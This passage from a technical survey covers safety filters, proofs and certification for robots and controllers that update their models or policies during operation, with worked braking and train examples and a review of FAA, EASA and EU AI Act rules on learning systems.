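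Each safe set in such a family is correct for its own parameters, but only if they stay the same. A proof that covers switching between sets has to include how the parameters can change. If the car's available braking can fall from 8 to 4 m/s² at any instant, the car needs 50 m to be safe at 20 m/s even while the road is dry, and knowing the current friction doesn't reduce that distance. If the available braking can fall by at most 1 m/s² per second, the car needs only 28.5 m. A friction estimate is therefore useful for safety when something limits how fast friction can change.

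### One proof for a whole family of models

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for later updates in the original safety proof. An expert writes the physics, the permitted actions and the safety condition as formulas containing unknown quantities and bounds on those quantities. The expert then uses a computer proof assistant to prove that the filter, which the paper calls a shield, is safe for all values within the bounds. Measurements supply the actual bounds during operation.

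In one example, a train must stop before a point e on the track. When the driver commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If B is the strongest braking command, θ_min is a lower bound on θ and φ_max is an upper bound on φ, the train can count on braking at θ_min·B − φ_max. The proof shows that the filter always preserves

x + v²/(2(θ_min·B − φ_max)) ≤ e

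where x is the train's position and v its speed. With B = 1 m/s², θ_min = 0.8 and φ_max = 0.1, a train at 20 m/s must keep 286 m in reserve. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.02, it needs only 215 m.

To tighten a bound, the filter averages n noisy measurements and adds a margin of zσ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z depends on the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. For a probability of one in 100 million, z is about 5.6. If σ is 0.1 m/s², the margin is 0.56 m/s² with one measurement and 0.11 m/s² with 25.

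Each such update uses part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designers accept. The theorem guarantees that an entire run is safe with probability at least one minus the budget, which is much stronger than a guarantee for each step. When the budget runs out, the filter stops tightening the bounds, but the guarantee still holds.

Two rules keep the statistics valid. The component that decides which measurements to average has no access to their values, so its selection cannot be biased towards favourable ones. The filter also never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle, because earlier measurements may have influenced where the train went next.

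The proof requires that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. This is reasonable for constants such as θ and φ, since better knowledge of a constant can only rule out possibilities. But the requirement also means the filter cannot handle a decrease in these constants. If the brakes overheat after the bounds have tightened, the bounds are wrong and the filter has no rule for loosening them.

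In a second example, the unknown can vary. The train travels over hills, and the designers assume that the slope's effect on its acceleration changes by at most k per metre of track. At speed v, the filter widens its bound on this effect at a rate of kv until a new measurement tightens it. The proof therefore holds even between a change and its detection, because the bound already allows for every change that the assumption permits. The same method should work for friction that changes at a limited rate over time, but not for friction that jumps suddenly.

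Feng and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulated tasks. The table gives the average return, a score for task performance, over three training runs. The last column gives the average number of times the agent without a filter crashed during training.

| Task | Return, no filter | Return, adaptive filter | Return, fixed filter | Crashes in training, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
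| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither filter allowed any crashes during or after training. The simulators satisfied the filters' assumptions, so this result mainly confirms that the software matches the theorem. The returns are more informative because they show that adaptation recovered much of the performance lost with a fixed filter. In the bridge task, the agent with the adaptive filter learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

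The method needs expert work for each kind of machine. The four tasks produced 32 statements to prove. The proof assistant could prove 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Writing suitable formulas for a walking robot with 36 state variables would be much harder.

### Testing many models over a short window

Adaptive barrier functions update the model inside the barrier condition as the estimate of an unknown parameter improves. Robust versions keep a set of possible parameter values and enforce the condition for all of them. AL-Sunni and colleagues point out that the standard robust version assumes the parameter is constant. The set shrinks as measurements arrive and never grows, so the method suits a payload of unknown mass but not one that falls off in flight.

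Their own filter, LBA-CBF, forgets old data on purpose. At every step it gives each candidate model j a score

E_j = sum over the last W steps of (measured state − state predicted by model j)²

with weights that make the different state variables comparable. It retains every model whose score is within a tolerance η of the best, and accepts only actions that satisfy the barrier condition for all retained models. With η = 0 it keeps only the best fit, as in the flights described earlier. With a very large η it keeps the whole bank and becomes an ordinary worst-case filter. After W steps, no data from before a change remain in the window. In the main simulation W was 5, or a tenth of a second.

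In that simulation, a quadrotor carrying 30% extra mass flew through five gates while the wind reversed three times without warning. With LBA-CBF, it reached the goal safely from all 26 starting positions, even with η = 0. It succeeded from 88% of them with a robust adaptive filter, and from 62% with each of two filters that estimate an unknown force, one of which is based on L1 control. A worst-case filter avoided collisions only by making the quadrotor climb out of the test area within 0.35 seconds. In further simulations that included altered courses, raising η from 0 to 0.05 increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm.

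The comparison somewhat favours LBA-CBF, because its models included the payload's effect on the rotors' control, whereas the three other adaptive methods modelled only an additional force. Its bank of models also extended well beyond the true conditions, with winds up to 4.7 times as strong as the real one. Before every collision under the other adaptive methods, the filter reached a state near an obstacle where it found no action that satisfied all the conditions, so the software applied the unfiltered command. LBA-CBF would also apply the unfiltered command in such a state.

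The safety theorem assumes that an acceptable action exists at every step and that a change in the dynamics does not by itself make any of the barrier's intermediate conditions fail. If the road turns wet when the braking car has only 30 m left at 20 m/s, no sequence of actions prevents a crash. The first assumption must then fail before the car reaches the obstacle, so the theorem does not cover this case. The theorem also requires η to be large enough to retain a suitably cautious model. AL-Sunni and colleagues choose η by experiment and leave a method for setting it during operation to future work.

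A short window also discards useful evidence. While the car coasts, the wet-road and dry-road models predict the same motion, so a filter with a positive tolerance keeps both and guards against a wet road. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the models predict 19.2 m/s on a dry road and 19.6 m/s on a wet one, so the filter can rule one out. But if the car then coasts for another tenth of a second, the window no longer contains the braking, and the filter has to allow for a wet road again. On a dry road, the car would have to keep testing its brakes or drive as if the road were wet. If the tolerance η is 0, small differences and sensor noise may decide which model the filter uses, and it could choose the dry-road model on a wet road.

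This is less of a problem when the task itself keeps producing evidence, as when wind pushes a quadrotor or a car slides on its tyres. On a small race car with slippery plastic tyres, AL-Sunni and colleagues used a bank of 10,000 tyre models to update a predictive controller with barrier constraints. The car completed six laps while its tyres kept slipping. With a fixed model, the controller was so cautious that the car strayed from its course and crashed.

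### Repairing the safety value function during operation

Tonkens and colleagues start from an approximate safety value function and correct it while the robot moves. The function h may come from a neural network, a hand-built formula or the situation before the change. The method stores h on a grid and repeatedly applies

h ← min{ g, h + Δ·r }

where g is the current safety margin, Δ is a time step of 0.1 seconds, and r is the rate at which h changes under the best control and the worst disturbance. If the repetition converges, the result is a valid safety value function for the new conditions. Starting from a roughly correct h usually takes far fewer repetitions than starting from scratch.

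This rule can temporarily mark more unsafe states as safe. A more cautious version, SafeAdapt-refineCBF, first uses h ← h + Δ·min{0, r}, which can only lower the values of h. Once they settle, it switches to the first rule so that the safe set can grow again. A third version, HJ-Patch, recomputes only the grid points near the boundary that may be wrong. It is fast enough to run on an ordinary processor, but it cannot enlarge the safe set.

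For the two cautious versions, Tonkens and colleagues prove that the set of states wrongly marked as safe never grows from one repetition to the next, as long as conditions stay the same after the change. They state that this does not guarantee the robot's safety when an update unexpectedly shrinks the safe set, because the robot may already be in a wrongly marked state. They suggest steering it towards the nearest state that is still safe, or tightening the filter's condition, but the actuators may not be strong enough to meet the tighter condition.

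The braking car illustrates the delay. When the road turns wet, the stored value at 20 m/s and 30 m is 5 m. Under the wet-road model, the value falls at 10 m/s even with full braking, so the first repetition lowers it to 4 m, and it does not become negative until the sixth. At the two to five repetitions per second typical of the hardware tests, six repetitions take 1.2 to 3 seconds. Until the values converge, n repetitions guarantee at most 0.1n seconds of safety, so the guaranteed period grows by no more than half a second for every second that passes.

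The robots in the experiments had enough room for this delay. A quadrotor flew towards a goal behind a large block that also hid a second obstacle. With updates, it detected the second obstacle, computed a new safe set in under two seconds and reached the goal in all ten flights, whereas without updates it collided in all ten. In a narrow passage with a fan, it succeeded in nine of ten flights with updates and in none without them.

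These flights show that the computation is fast enough for a small robot. They do not test whether the robot can detect an obstacle or wind, because the researchers simulated the sensors that reported both and had measured the range of disturbances for each fan speed beforehand. Tonkens and colleagues also note that the method needs an accurate dynamics model and can handle only a few state variables, at most four for updates during operation.

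In a simulation with a wheeled robot, filters that treated two obstacles separately led to collisions, because a position can be safe with respect to each obstacle alone but leave no way to avoid both. Recomputing the safe set from scratch was too slow. HJ-Patch kept the robot safe in nine of ten runs, and a delay in passing the new values to the filter may explain the one failure. Claims about how fast such a method reacts should therefore include communication time as well as computation time.

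### When a learned world model is wrong

A robot that works from camera images may have no equations to update. It can instead use a world model that summarises each image as a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next one. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) adjust a safety filter based on how wrong the model's recent predictions were.

One method measures, after every step, the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one inferred from the new image. It uses these errors to set a radius, following the same adaptive rule that ACoFi uses for its threshold. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. Larger errors widen the search and make the filter intervene earlier. A maximum radius, set from calibration runs, keeps the search away from latent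 states that don't correspond to any real situation.

In a simulated test, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi did not respond in time and the car crashed. ACoFi compares two safety estimates, but both came from training in the same incorrect world model, so they could agree and still be wrong. A filter that measures disagreement among several neural networks also failed, because the networks agreed on the wrong prediction. The error in the latent state rose sharply as soon as the car entered the area, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

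Another experiment consisted of 480 runs in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Some runs replayed movements that had originally failed, and the filter had to prevent the failure. When the world model received images that were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old, the new method prevented twice as many of these failures as the best rival. In simulated tests where an arm places a globe on a shelf, errors introduced during deployment made the arm leave more tasks unfinished with the new filter. The filter based on disagreement had fewer failures here than the new one, but it often left the arm stuck.

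The theorem behind the method limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it does not directly limit how often the robot fails. With the simulated arm's settings, the limit over T steps is 30% of steps plus 17/T, or 47% when T is 100, with 95% confidence. With the real arm's settings, it is 45% plus 17/T, with 75% confidence. The theorem assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's interventions can break this assumption.

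They describe the method as reactive and without a formal safety guarantee. It needs at least one wrong prediction before it can widen the radius, and that prediction may come too late. A car coasting onto a wet road would produce no unusual error until it braked, unless the camera could detect that the road was wet.

### Which proofs include the update

The methods differ in whether the proof covers the robot while it updates or only the safe set that it has afterwards.

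| Method | What the proof covers | After a sudden shrinking change |
|---|---|---|
| Farokhi and colleagues | Every update, for a linear system that does not change | No guarantee |
| General safety framework | Each recomputed safe set, if the learned range is right | The fallback takes over once confidence falls |
| Borquez and colleagues | Each set in the family, for fixed parameters | The switch itself has no guarantee |
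| Feng and colleagues | Every update, for constants or for unknowns that vary at a limited rate | No guarantee if the change breaks the assumed limits |
| AL-Sunni and colleagues | Every update, if a cautious model is retained and an acceptable action exists | The assumptions exclude the hard case |
| Tonkens and colleagues | The repair of the value function | Explicitly no guarantee for the robot |
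| Cao and Bansal | How often prediction errors exceed a radius | The filter reacts after an error |

Feng and colleagues include the update in the safety analysis most fully, because their proof covers the statistics, the filter and the gradual ageing of information together. Farokhi and colleagues include it for a narrower class of systems and with a weaker guarantee, and AL-Sunni and colleagues include it under conditions that the robot cannot check itself. The other methods mainly repair the analysis after the robot has learned of a change, which can still prevent many accidents, as the flights by Tonkens and colleagues show.

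None of these methods can rescue a robot that no longer has any safe action. To prevent that situation, engineers have to decide in advance how far and how fast the dynamics might change. For gradual changes such as tyre wear, they can include a maximum rate of change in the safety proof. For sudden changes such as a patch of ice or a lost payload, the robot needs a safety margin large enough for the biggest change they consider credible. Faster detection reduces the extra margin needed to cover the delay before the robot responds.

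## Changing the policy after release

A robot in service gets new policy weights either by training on its own experience or from its developer, who retrains the policy elsewhere and sends out the result. In both cases, earlier tests and proofs apply to a policy the robot no longer runs.

Developers usually release new weights because the average success rate has gone up, but a higher average is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a robot hands tools to factory workers and fails in 10 of 100 handovers, each time by dropping the tool on the bench. After retraining, it fails in only 3 of 100 but is more dangerous, because in one of those failures it hits the worker's hand.

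Guarantees for the old policy do not carry over to the new one. Hu's certificate, for example, needs a new set of simulated runs after any change to the controller or the safe set. Physical trials take longer. Gao and colleagues calculate that 50 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 5.8%. They also calculate that developers need about 356 trials of each version to distinguish reliably between success rates of 60% and 70%.

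### Following one update through the system

An update can change the policy's behaviour, invalidate the monitor's calibration and make the policy incompatible with the filter, Gao and colleagues warn. They treat the choice of which checks to repeat as an open problem, and call for release tests that run the new policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback policy. Suppose a manufacturer retrains a driverless car's task policy to brake later, and leaves everything else as it was. The main checks are then:

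| Part of the system | Possible effect of the new weights | Check to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy | The car enters new states and may lose old skills | Trials on earlier tasks as well as new ones |
| Filter | The policy's outputs may have a new meaning or arrive later | Inputs, outputs and timing on each type of car |
| Monitor | The remaining failures are of a different kind | Missed failures and false alarms with the new policy |
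| Fallback policy | It takes over at smaller gaps than before | Takeovers from the states the new policy reaches |

A filter can check an action only if it interprets the action correctly. If the old policy output an acceleration and the new one outputs a target speed, the filter will treat an output of 5 as hard acceleration when it is actually a very low target speed.

An update can slow a system's control cycles without affecting its success rate. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a robot still succeeds in 96% of tasks after an update to its camera software, but the time within which 99% of its control cycles finish rises from 72 to 128 milliseconds, past the 100-millisecond deadline. A larger policy network could cause the same delay. At 20 m/s, a car travels 1.1 metres in the extra 56 milliseconds. In the first section's example,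 the filter stopped the car one metre short of the obstacle, so with this delay the car would hit it.

Changing the policy can make an unchanged monitor miss a larger share of failures. Suppose the monitor detects 95% of dropped objects but only 20% of badly seated parts. In 1,000 tasks, the old policy drops 100 objects and seats 20 parts badly, so the monitor misses 21 of 120 failures, or 17.5%. The new policy drops 20 objects and still seats 20 parts badly, so the monitor misses 17 of 40 failures, or 42.5%. The monitor misses fewer failures in total, but a guarantee that it misses at most a fifth of failures no longer holds.

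*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) studies this problem with a simulated arm that stacks cubes or places them in a tray. In each round the arm makes 100 attempts, a filter accepts some of them, and the method refits the policy to those. If a faulty judge does the filtering, the failures it misses become training examples. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against evaluating a final policy with the same learned judge that supplied its training reward.

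The fallback policy may need more than new tests if it shares part of its neural network with the task policy, because retraining the task policy may have changed the fallback too.

Rolling back a bad update has to restore a compatible set of weights, calibration and control software. Even that may not bring back the old behaviour if the machine has changed physically. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) warns against retraining after every deviation, because a policy can learn to compensate for a deteriorating machine. A loose camera mount, for example, needs repair and recalibration.

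### Learning under a filter that stays fixed

An update to the task policy is easiest to justify when a fixed filter checks every action. A perfect filter, meaning the least-restrictive one that Hsu and colleagues describe, does not lower the best performance the task policy can safely reach.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, extend this result to the learning process. They treat the filter φ as part of the world in which the policy learns. When the policy proposes action u in state x, both the reward and the next state come from the filtered action φ(x, u). They prove that:

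1. The system stays safe throughout training, however bad the early versions of the policy are.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return with the filter, then running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best that any safe policy can achieve.

A perfect filter never changes a safe action, so every safe policy earns as much with the filter as without it. The filter also lets only safe actions reach the machine, whatever the policy proposes. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best return among safe policies.

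The theorem assumes that every training run starts in the safe set and that the dynamics, the reward and the filter never change, so it does not cover a robot that updates its filter or its dynamics while the policy is learning.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled robot with more than 40 sensor readings. In one task the robot drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a square wall. One filter ran a short simulation of each proposed action, much as the gameplay filter does, to check whether the robot could then stop safely. With this filter, the robot had no collisions in five training runs on each task. Another filter, which relied on a neural network's safety values, allowed some collisions, but fewer than occurred under two standard learning methods without a filter. The filtered policies performed at least as well as the unfiltered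 ones.

The lack of collisions mainly confirms the theorem, because stopping was always safe and the filter could simulate the robot exactly. The scores are more informative, because many researchers expected filtering to limit what a policy could learn.

A filter that is too cautious keeps the robot safe but limits what it can achieve, since the policy can only use behaviour that the filter permits. A filter that is too permissive approves some unsafe actions, and learning can make the robot take them more often. Suppose a filter wrongly approves a fast turn close to a wall, and the turn causes a crash one time in 200. If the turn saves time, the policy may learn to take it on every trip. The crash rate then rises, even though the filter has not changed, because the robot makes the unsafe turn more often.

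Removing the filter after training can be much worse. One policy might brake before an obstacle, while another never brakes but relies on the filter to do so at the same moment. Both produce the same motion and earn the same reward, so the learning algorithm does not favor the first. Without the filter, the second policy crashes. Oh and colleagues therefore specify that engineers must deploy the policy with the filter it trained under.

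Penalizing each intervention would push the algorithm toward the first policy. The penalty would not lower the best possible task reward if the filter were perfect, because a policy can always propose the safe action the filter would have chosen. But with an overcautious filter, the penalty could also teach the policy to avoid useful actions that are safe.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that frequent use of a fallback controller may also hide from developers that the policy under it is getting worse. Any safety claim then applies to the policy and controller together, and developers need intervention records to judge the policy itself. For example, if a car's collision count stays at zero while interventions rise from 2 to 40 per 1,000 km, its passengers depend much more on those interventions than before.

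### A certified region of weights

Some updates change a network whose own behaviour has to meet a specification. Parameter projection could enforce the specification if engineers knew safe limits for the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute such limits as follows:

1. Choose a property and a limit δ, such as an error rate of at most 10% on a task the network already performs.
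2. Give every weight an interval that contains its present value. Together, the intervals form a box.
3. For each test example, calculate the range of outputs that the network could produce with any weights in the box. This gives an upper bound on the error rate anywhere in the box.
4. Make the box as large as possible while the bound stays within the limit. The search maximises (size of the box) + λ × (δ − error bound), and raises λ whenever the bound exceeds δ.
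5. Let any training method propose new weights. If a weight lies outside its interval, move it to the nearest end.

The guarantee then holds for any number of updates, whatever data they use. If the network has to preserve several properties, the new weights must lie inside all of the corresponding boxes.

The calculation in the third step passes intervals through the network one layer at a time. If a layer multiplies an input of 2 by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the output lies between 1.8 and 2.2. After ten such layers, it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 5.2. In larger networks, the method also overestimates the range because it does not account for which values can occur together. Deep networks therefore tend to get boxes in which the early layers can hardly change.

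The test examples are also only a sample. To certify with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 10%, the error bound on a sample of 1,000 examples must be at most 6.1%. This correction for sampling assumes that the examples are independent, but successive images from a robot's camera are not.

Calculating the bounds once takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally, but the search does this many times. In one example, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps. The boxes that left the most room for learning the next task came early in the search, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save several boxes as it runs.

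The experiments cover image and text classification but not control tasks. In one, a small network learned handwritten digits two at a time. In others, only the last layer of a larger network changed after the first task. The method usually performed about as well as methods without guarantees, and its certificates were strong enough to be useful on several of the text tasks.

However, the certificates can leave little room for learning. In one test, a network confined to its box reached only 20% accuracy on the next pair of digits. Accuracy rose to 73% on average when the search used a small sample of the next pair and kept 82.5% of the weights fixed, though it varied widely between runs. Robot developers would similarly need some idea of what the robot will have to learn later.

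Even for a robot's policy, a certificate of this kind would only prove a limit on the network's average error over a fixed distribution of situations. It would not cover the closed loop, in which each action affects what the robot encounters next. New weights lead the robot into other situations, and a 1% error rate could include every decision made just before a collision.

A barrier function could connect the two kinds of proof. Engineers would have to show that, for every state in the safe set, any weights in the box produce an action that satisfies the barrier condition. The robot would then stay in the safe set after every update, as long as its dynamics model was right. But the intervals would have to cover states as well as weights, which would make the bounds looser and the box smaller.

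### Repairing a controller that fails verification

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) work directly on the closed loop in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Their method, ReachECO, takes a trained controller that has failed a safety proof and changes it until it passes. The method applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and use one action throughout each cell.

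A verifier follows boxes of possible states forward through the controller and the dynamics model. Suppose it finds that the braking car can hit the obstacle at 20 m/s on a dry road. Changing the last action before the collision does not help, because the car is already going too fast. ReachECO therefore goes back one control step at a time and looks for an action after which every possible next state still has a safe continuation. With ten steps per second, it would go back about 13 steps, to when the car is 26 m from the obstacle.

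Repairs for different failures can conflict, since each cell can have only one action. A solver looks for a set of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. The verifier then rechecks the system from the earliest step the changes could affect. If the set of reachable states stops growing without touching the failure set, the controller is safe for all time from every starting state in the analysis.

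Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO reports as certified is safe under the dynamics model, and that the search always ends, although it may end without a repair. They tested it on three simulated problems:

| Problem | Controllers repaired or certified | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 5 of 5, for all time | 12.6% on average | 19 seconds on average |
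| Docking | 3 of 3, until docked | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Driving past two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 seconds |

The controller in the last row had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, yet the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. The collision may have been a rare failure that the samples missed or a false alarm caused by the verifier's approximations, but in either case the repair made the proof possible.

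In the car-following problem, ReachECO changed 8.2% of the controller, while fine-tuning the same type of controller until the proof succeeded changed 96.9%. Both methods used the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. Another fine-tuning method, which used only the definition of a collision, did not produce a controller that was safe in every test run.

The repaired controller gives exactly the same output as before outside the changed cells, but a run that passes through a changed cell can continue differently, even in cells that stayed the same. The new proof covers this for every starting state in the analysis, but not for other starting states, where a run could in principle have been safe before the repair and unsafe after it. One docking controller passed without any changes but failed in 4.4% of runs from a wider set of starting positions.

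No theorem rules out a drop in task performance, but performance did not fall in the tests that measured it. In the car-following problem, the average score rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

Kresse and colleagues also tried an existing method on the same problem that corrects a network's outputs in regions where they are known to be wrong. It changed only 1.2% of a controller that was safer to begin with. But the method needed the set of unavoidable crashes to identify the wrong outputs, and the available verifier could not handle the patched network, so they could not prove that correcting the outputs had made the closed loop safe.

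ReachECO has so far worked only on systems with few state variables, and it is still far from handling a walking robot or a camera-guided arm. Long searches also take a lot of computation, since 13 steps with 11 possible actions at each step allow more than 34 trillion sequences. In the larger car-following test without the set of unavoidable crashes, the researchers could search far enough back only by limiting the search to full braking.

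### Robots that learn in service

These proofs cannot cover most of the robots that now improve through deployment. In *Learning While Deploying*, 16 two-armed robots pooled their data from eight tasks, including restocking groceries and tasks that took three to five minutes. A single policy, trained by reinforcement learning on the robots' own attempts and on human interventions, reached an average success rate of 95%.

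Learning can also be fast. Gao and colleagues describe Real-Time EXPO-FT, in which a small network trained by reinforcement learning corrects the actions of a larger, slower one. On four tasks with moving objects, successes rose from 50 to 116 out of 120 after at most ten minutes of data collection per task. People still had to reset the scene and define a reward for each task.

The main evidence from these projects, and from the 96-robot fleet described earlier, is success rates, not a safety proof or a count of harmful events. Even if none of the 120 final trials of Real-Time EXPO-FT had caused harm, the true rate of harmful events could still be as high as 2.5%. At that rate, a fleet of 96 robots that each performed 100 tasks a day would cause about 240 harmful events daily.

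Human support makes the rates harder to interpret. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators judged the outcomes and reset the environment. An operator who steps in before a collision lowers the recorded number of collisions, as a safety filter would, so developers should report how often operators step in with each version of the policy.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* recommends releasing updates in stages. The new version first runs in shadow, receiving real sensor data without controlling the robot. Developers then deploy it to a small part of the fleet and compare it with the old version on success, unsafe actions, delays and interventions. If it misses thresholds set in advance, the system automatically returns to the old version.

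The shadow stage can find wrong outputs and slow computation, but only in situations that the old policy gets into. It cannot show where the new policy's actions would lead, so the small release is the first test of the closed loop. If ten robots each perform 100 tasks a day, they need three days without a harmful event to show, with 95% confidence, that such events occur in fewer than 0.1% of tasks. If they received new weights every day, they would never collect that much evidence about any one version.

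## How certification rules treat systems that keep learning

Frequent updates also make certification harder, because the evidence normally covers a fixed configuration, meaning one design running one version of its software. The manufacturer tests and analyses that configuration. An authority, an outside assessor or, for some products, the manufacturer itself then decides whether the evidence is good enough, and every machine sold must match the approved configuration. When the manufacturer changes the design, it has to work out which evidence still applies and replace the rest.

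Engineers can pool experience from systems with the same fixed configuration. If 500 aircraft with identical software each fly 20 hours without a failure, engineers have 10,000 hours of evidence about one system, enough for 95% confidence that it fails less than once in about 3,300 hours. If every aircraft has learned from its own flights, there are 500 systems with 20 hours of evidence each. Taken alone, 20 hours is enough for 95% confidence only that an aircraft fails less than once in about seven hours. The 500 versions would have much in common, but engineers would have to analyse the learning to know how much of the evidence they could pool. After an accident, investigators would also need the exact version that was on board.

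Regulators can prohibit learning during operation, approve a defined set of changes in advance, or allow changes as long as the manufacturer keeps its safety argument up to date. Aviation authorities mostly take the first approach. The EU AI Act and US medical-device law provide for advance approval, and the rules for automated vehicles rely more on continuous updates to the safety argument.

### Aviation: approving each version before it flies

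The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates learned AI from learning AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (August 2024). Developers train a learned AI system beforehand, and it stays the same in operation. One example is the collision-avoidance standard ACAS X, whose risk models came from machine learning. Developers may train a new version on data from service, but each new version must go through safety assurance before it flies.

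Learning AI keeps changing in operation, so nobody can qualify each version. Instead, the FAA writes, "the safety assurance strategy will need to address the learning itself", but its roadmap contains no method for analyzing the safety of that learning. The FAA has in effect postponed learning in operation without banning it. It treats learning systems as a research topic and expects that they may need new regulations, for instance on active monitoring or recurrent certification. The roadmap is a non-binding plan, and its section on certifying aircraft covers only learned AI, which does not change in operation.

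Even a fixed neural network is hard to certify under the existing process. Engineers normally trace each part of an aircraft's software back to a requirement for the whole aircraft, and they cannot do this for thousands of learned weights. The FAA expects its regulations to be adequate for learned AI because they specify the required performance, not the technology, but it considers the detailed guidance on software and hardware inadequate.

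Under the FAA's distinction, much of the adaptation in this field also happens within a single version. A traffic predictor with fixed weights, or a fixed equation that estimates road friction, most naturally counts as learned AI, although its output depends on what it has observed. Approval of that version therefore has to cover every belief the system could form. If every test run started with an accurate belief, the braking car that mistakes a wet road for a dry one could be approved.

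The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended its guidance on machine learning in stages. Its 2024 concept paper concentrated on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and left reinforcement learning for later. EASA would at first accept supervised learning only in components below the two highest assurance levels, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A neural flight controller that kept learning in the air would therefore have raised two problems, its criticality and its continued learning.

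In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next issue for comment. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA is developing binding rules separately. It has proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would incorporate these specifications into the regulations for each area of aviation.

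The evidence that EASA expects about updates is mostly organisational. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists configuration control, change management and monitoring after deployment. It suggests asking applicants how they will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour. These questions are useful, but an applicant could answer them and still miss slow drift. In the counterexample by Rohrs and colleagues, the adaptive controller's output appeared to have settled while its gains were moving towards instability. An applicant who monitored only performance would have noticed nothing until late, so the quantities that a system learns need monitoring too.

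### Changes approved in advance

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting a system on the market. A later substantial modification requires a new assessment. Systems that keep learning would trigger this rule constantly, so changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment "shall not constitute a substantial modification" (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

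To use the exception, the provider must describe the planned changes in detail, along with the "technical solutions adopted to ensure continuous compliance". The technical file must include signed test reports that cover the planned changes, and the instructions for use must list the changes.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a powered leg brace that adjusts its gain, which is how strongly its motor responds to the wearer's movements. Tests show that the brace is stable at every fixed gain from 0.5 to 2. The manufacturer declares in advance that the gain may vary within that range, so each adjustment is a planned change and needs no new assessment. But the tests do not show that the brace is safe while the gain is changing. In one of the runs by Rohrs and colleagues, the oscillation began to grow while the controller's two gains were still at values that would have been stable if fixed. The manufacturer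 therefore has to analyse the motor, the wearer's leg and the rule that adjusts the gain as one system.

The Act does not mention such an analysis. An assessor could demand it as part of the proof of continuous compliance, or could instead accept a list of permitted gains with a test report for each. Engineers can offer some suitable evidence for simple systems, such as the computed limits on network weights and the proofs for a whole family of dynamics models described in the previous two sections.

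A separate provision covers feedback loops, described in the amended text in Osborne Clarke as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must prevent such loops or make them as unlikely as possible, and must mitigate any that remain. The wording fits a hiring tool that learns only from the people it selected, or a robot that passes close to pedestrians, makes them step aside, and then learns from their altered paths. It is less clear whether the wording covers an oscillation between a controller's gain and the machine's motion, because the gain may be wrong without being biased in the usual sense.

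The Act also relies on checks after release. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, post-market monitoring is a way to deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn. Certificates from outside assessors expire after at most five years for AI in regulated products and at most four for other high-risk uses. This is a mild form of recurrent certification, since a system whose weights change every week can change many times before its certificate expires.

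These obligations do not apply yet. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), delayed them for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

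Even then, these provisions will not apply directly to most of the machines in this field. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to products covered by EU laws on road vehicles, drones and machinery. When the European Commission writes detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles and aircraft, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Medical devices stay on the list of directly covered products, so the provisions on continued learning could bind the maker of the leg brace but not the maker of a driverless car.

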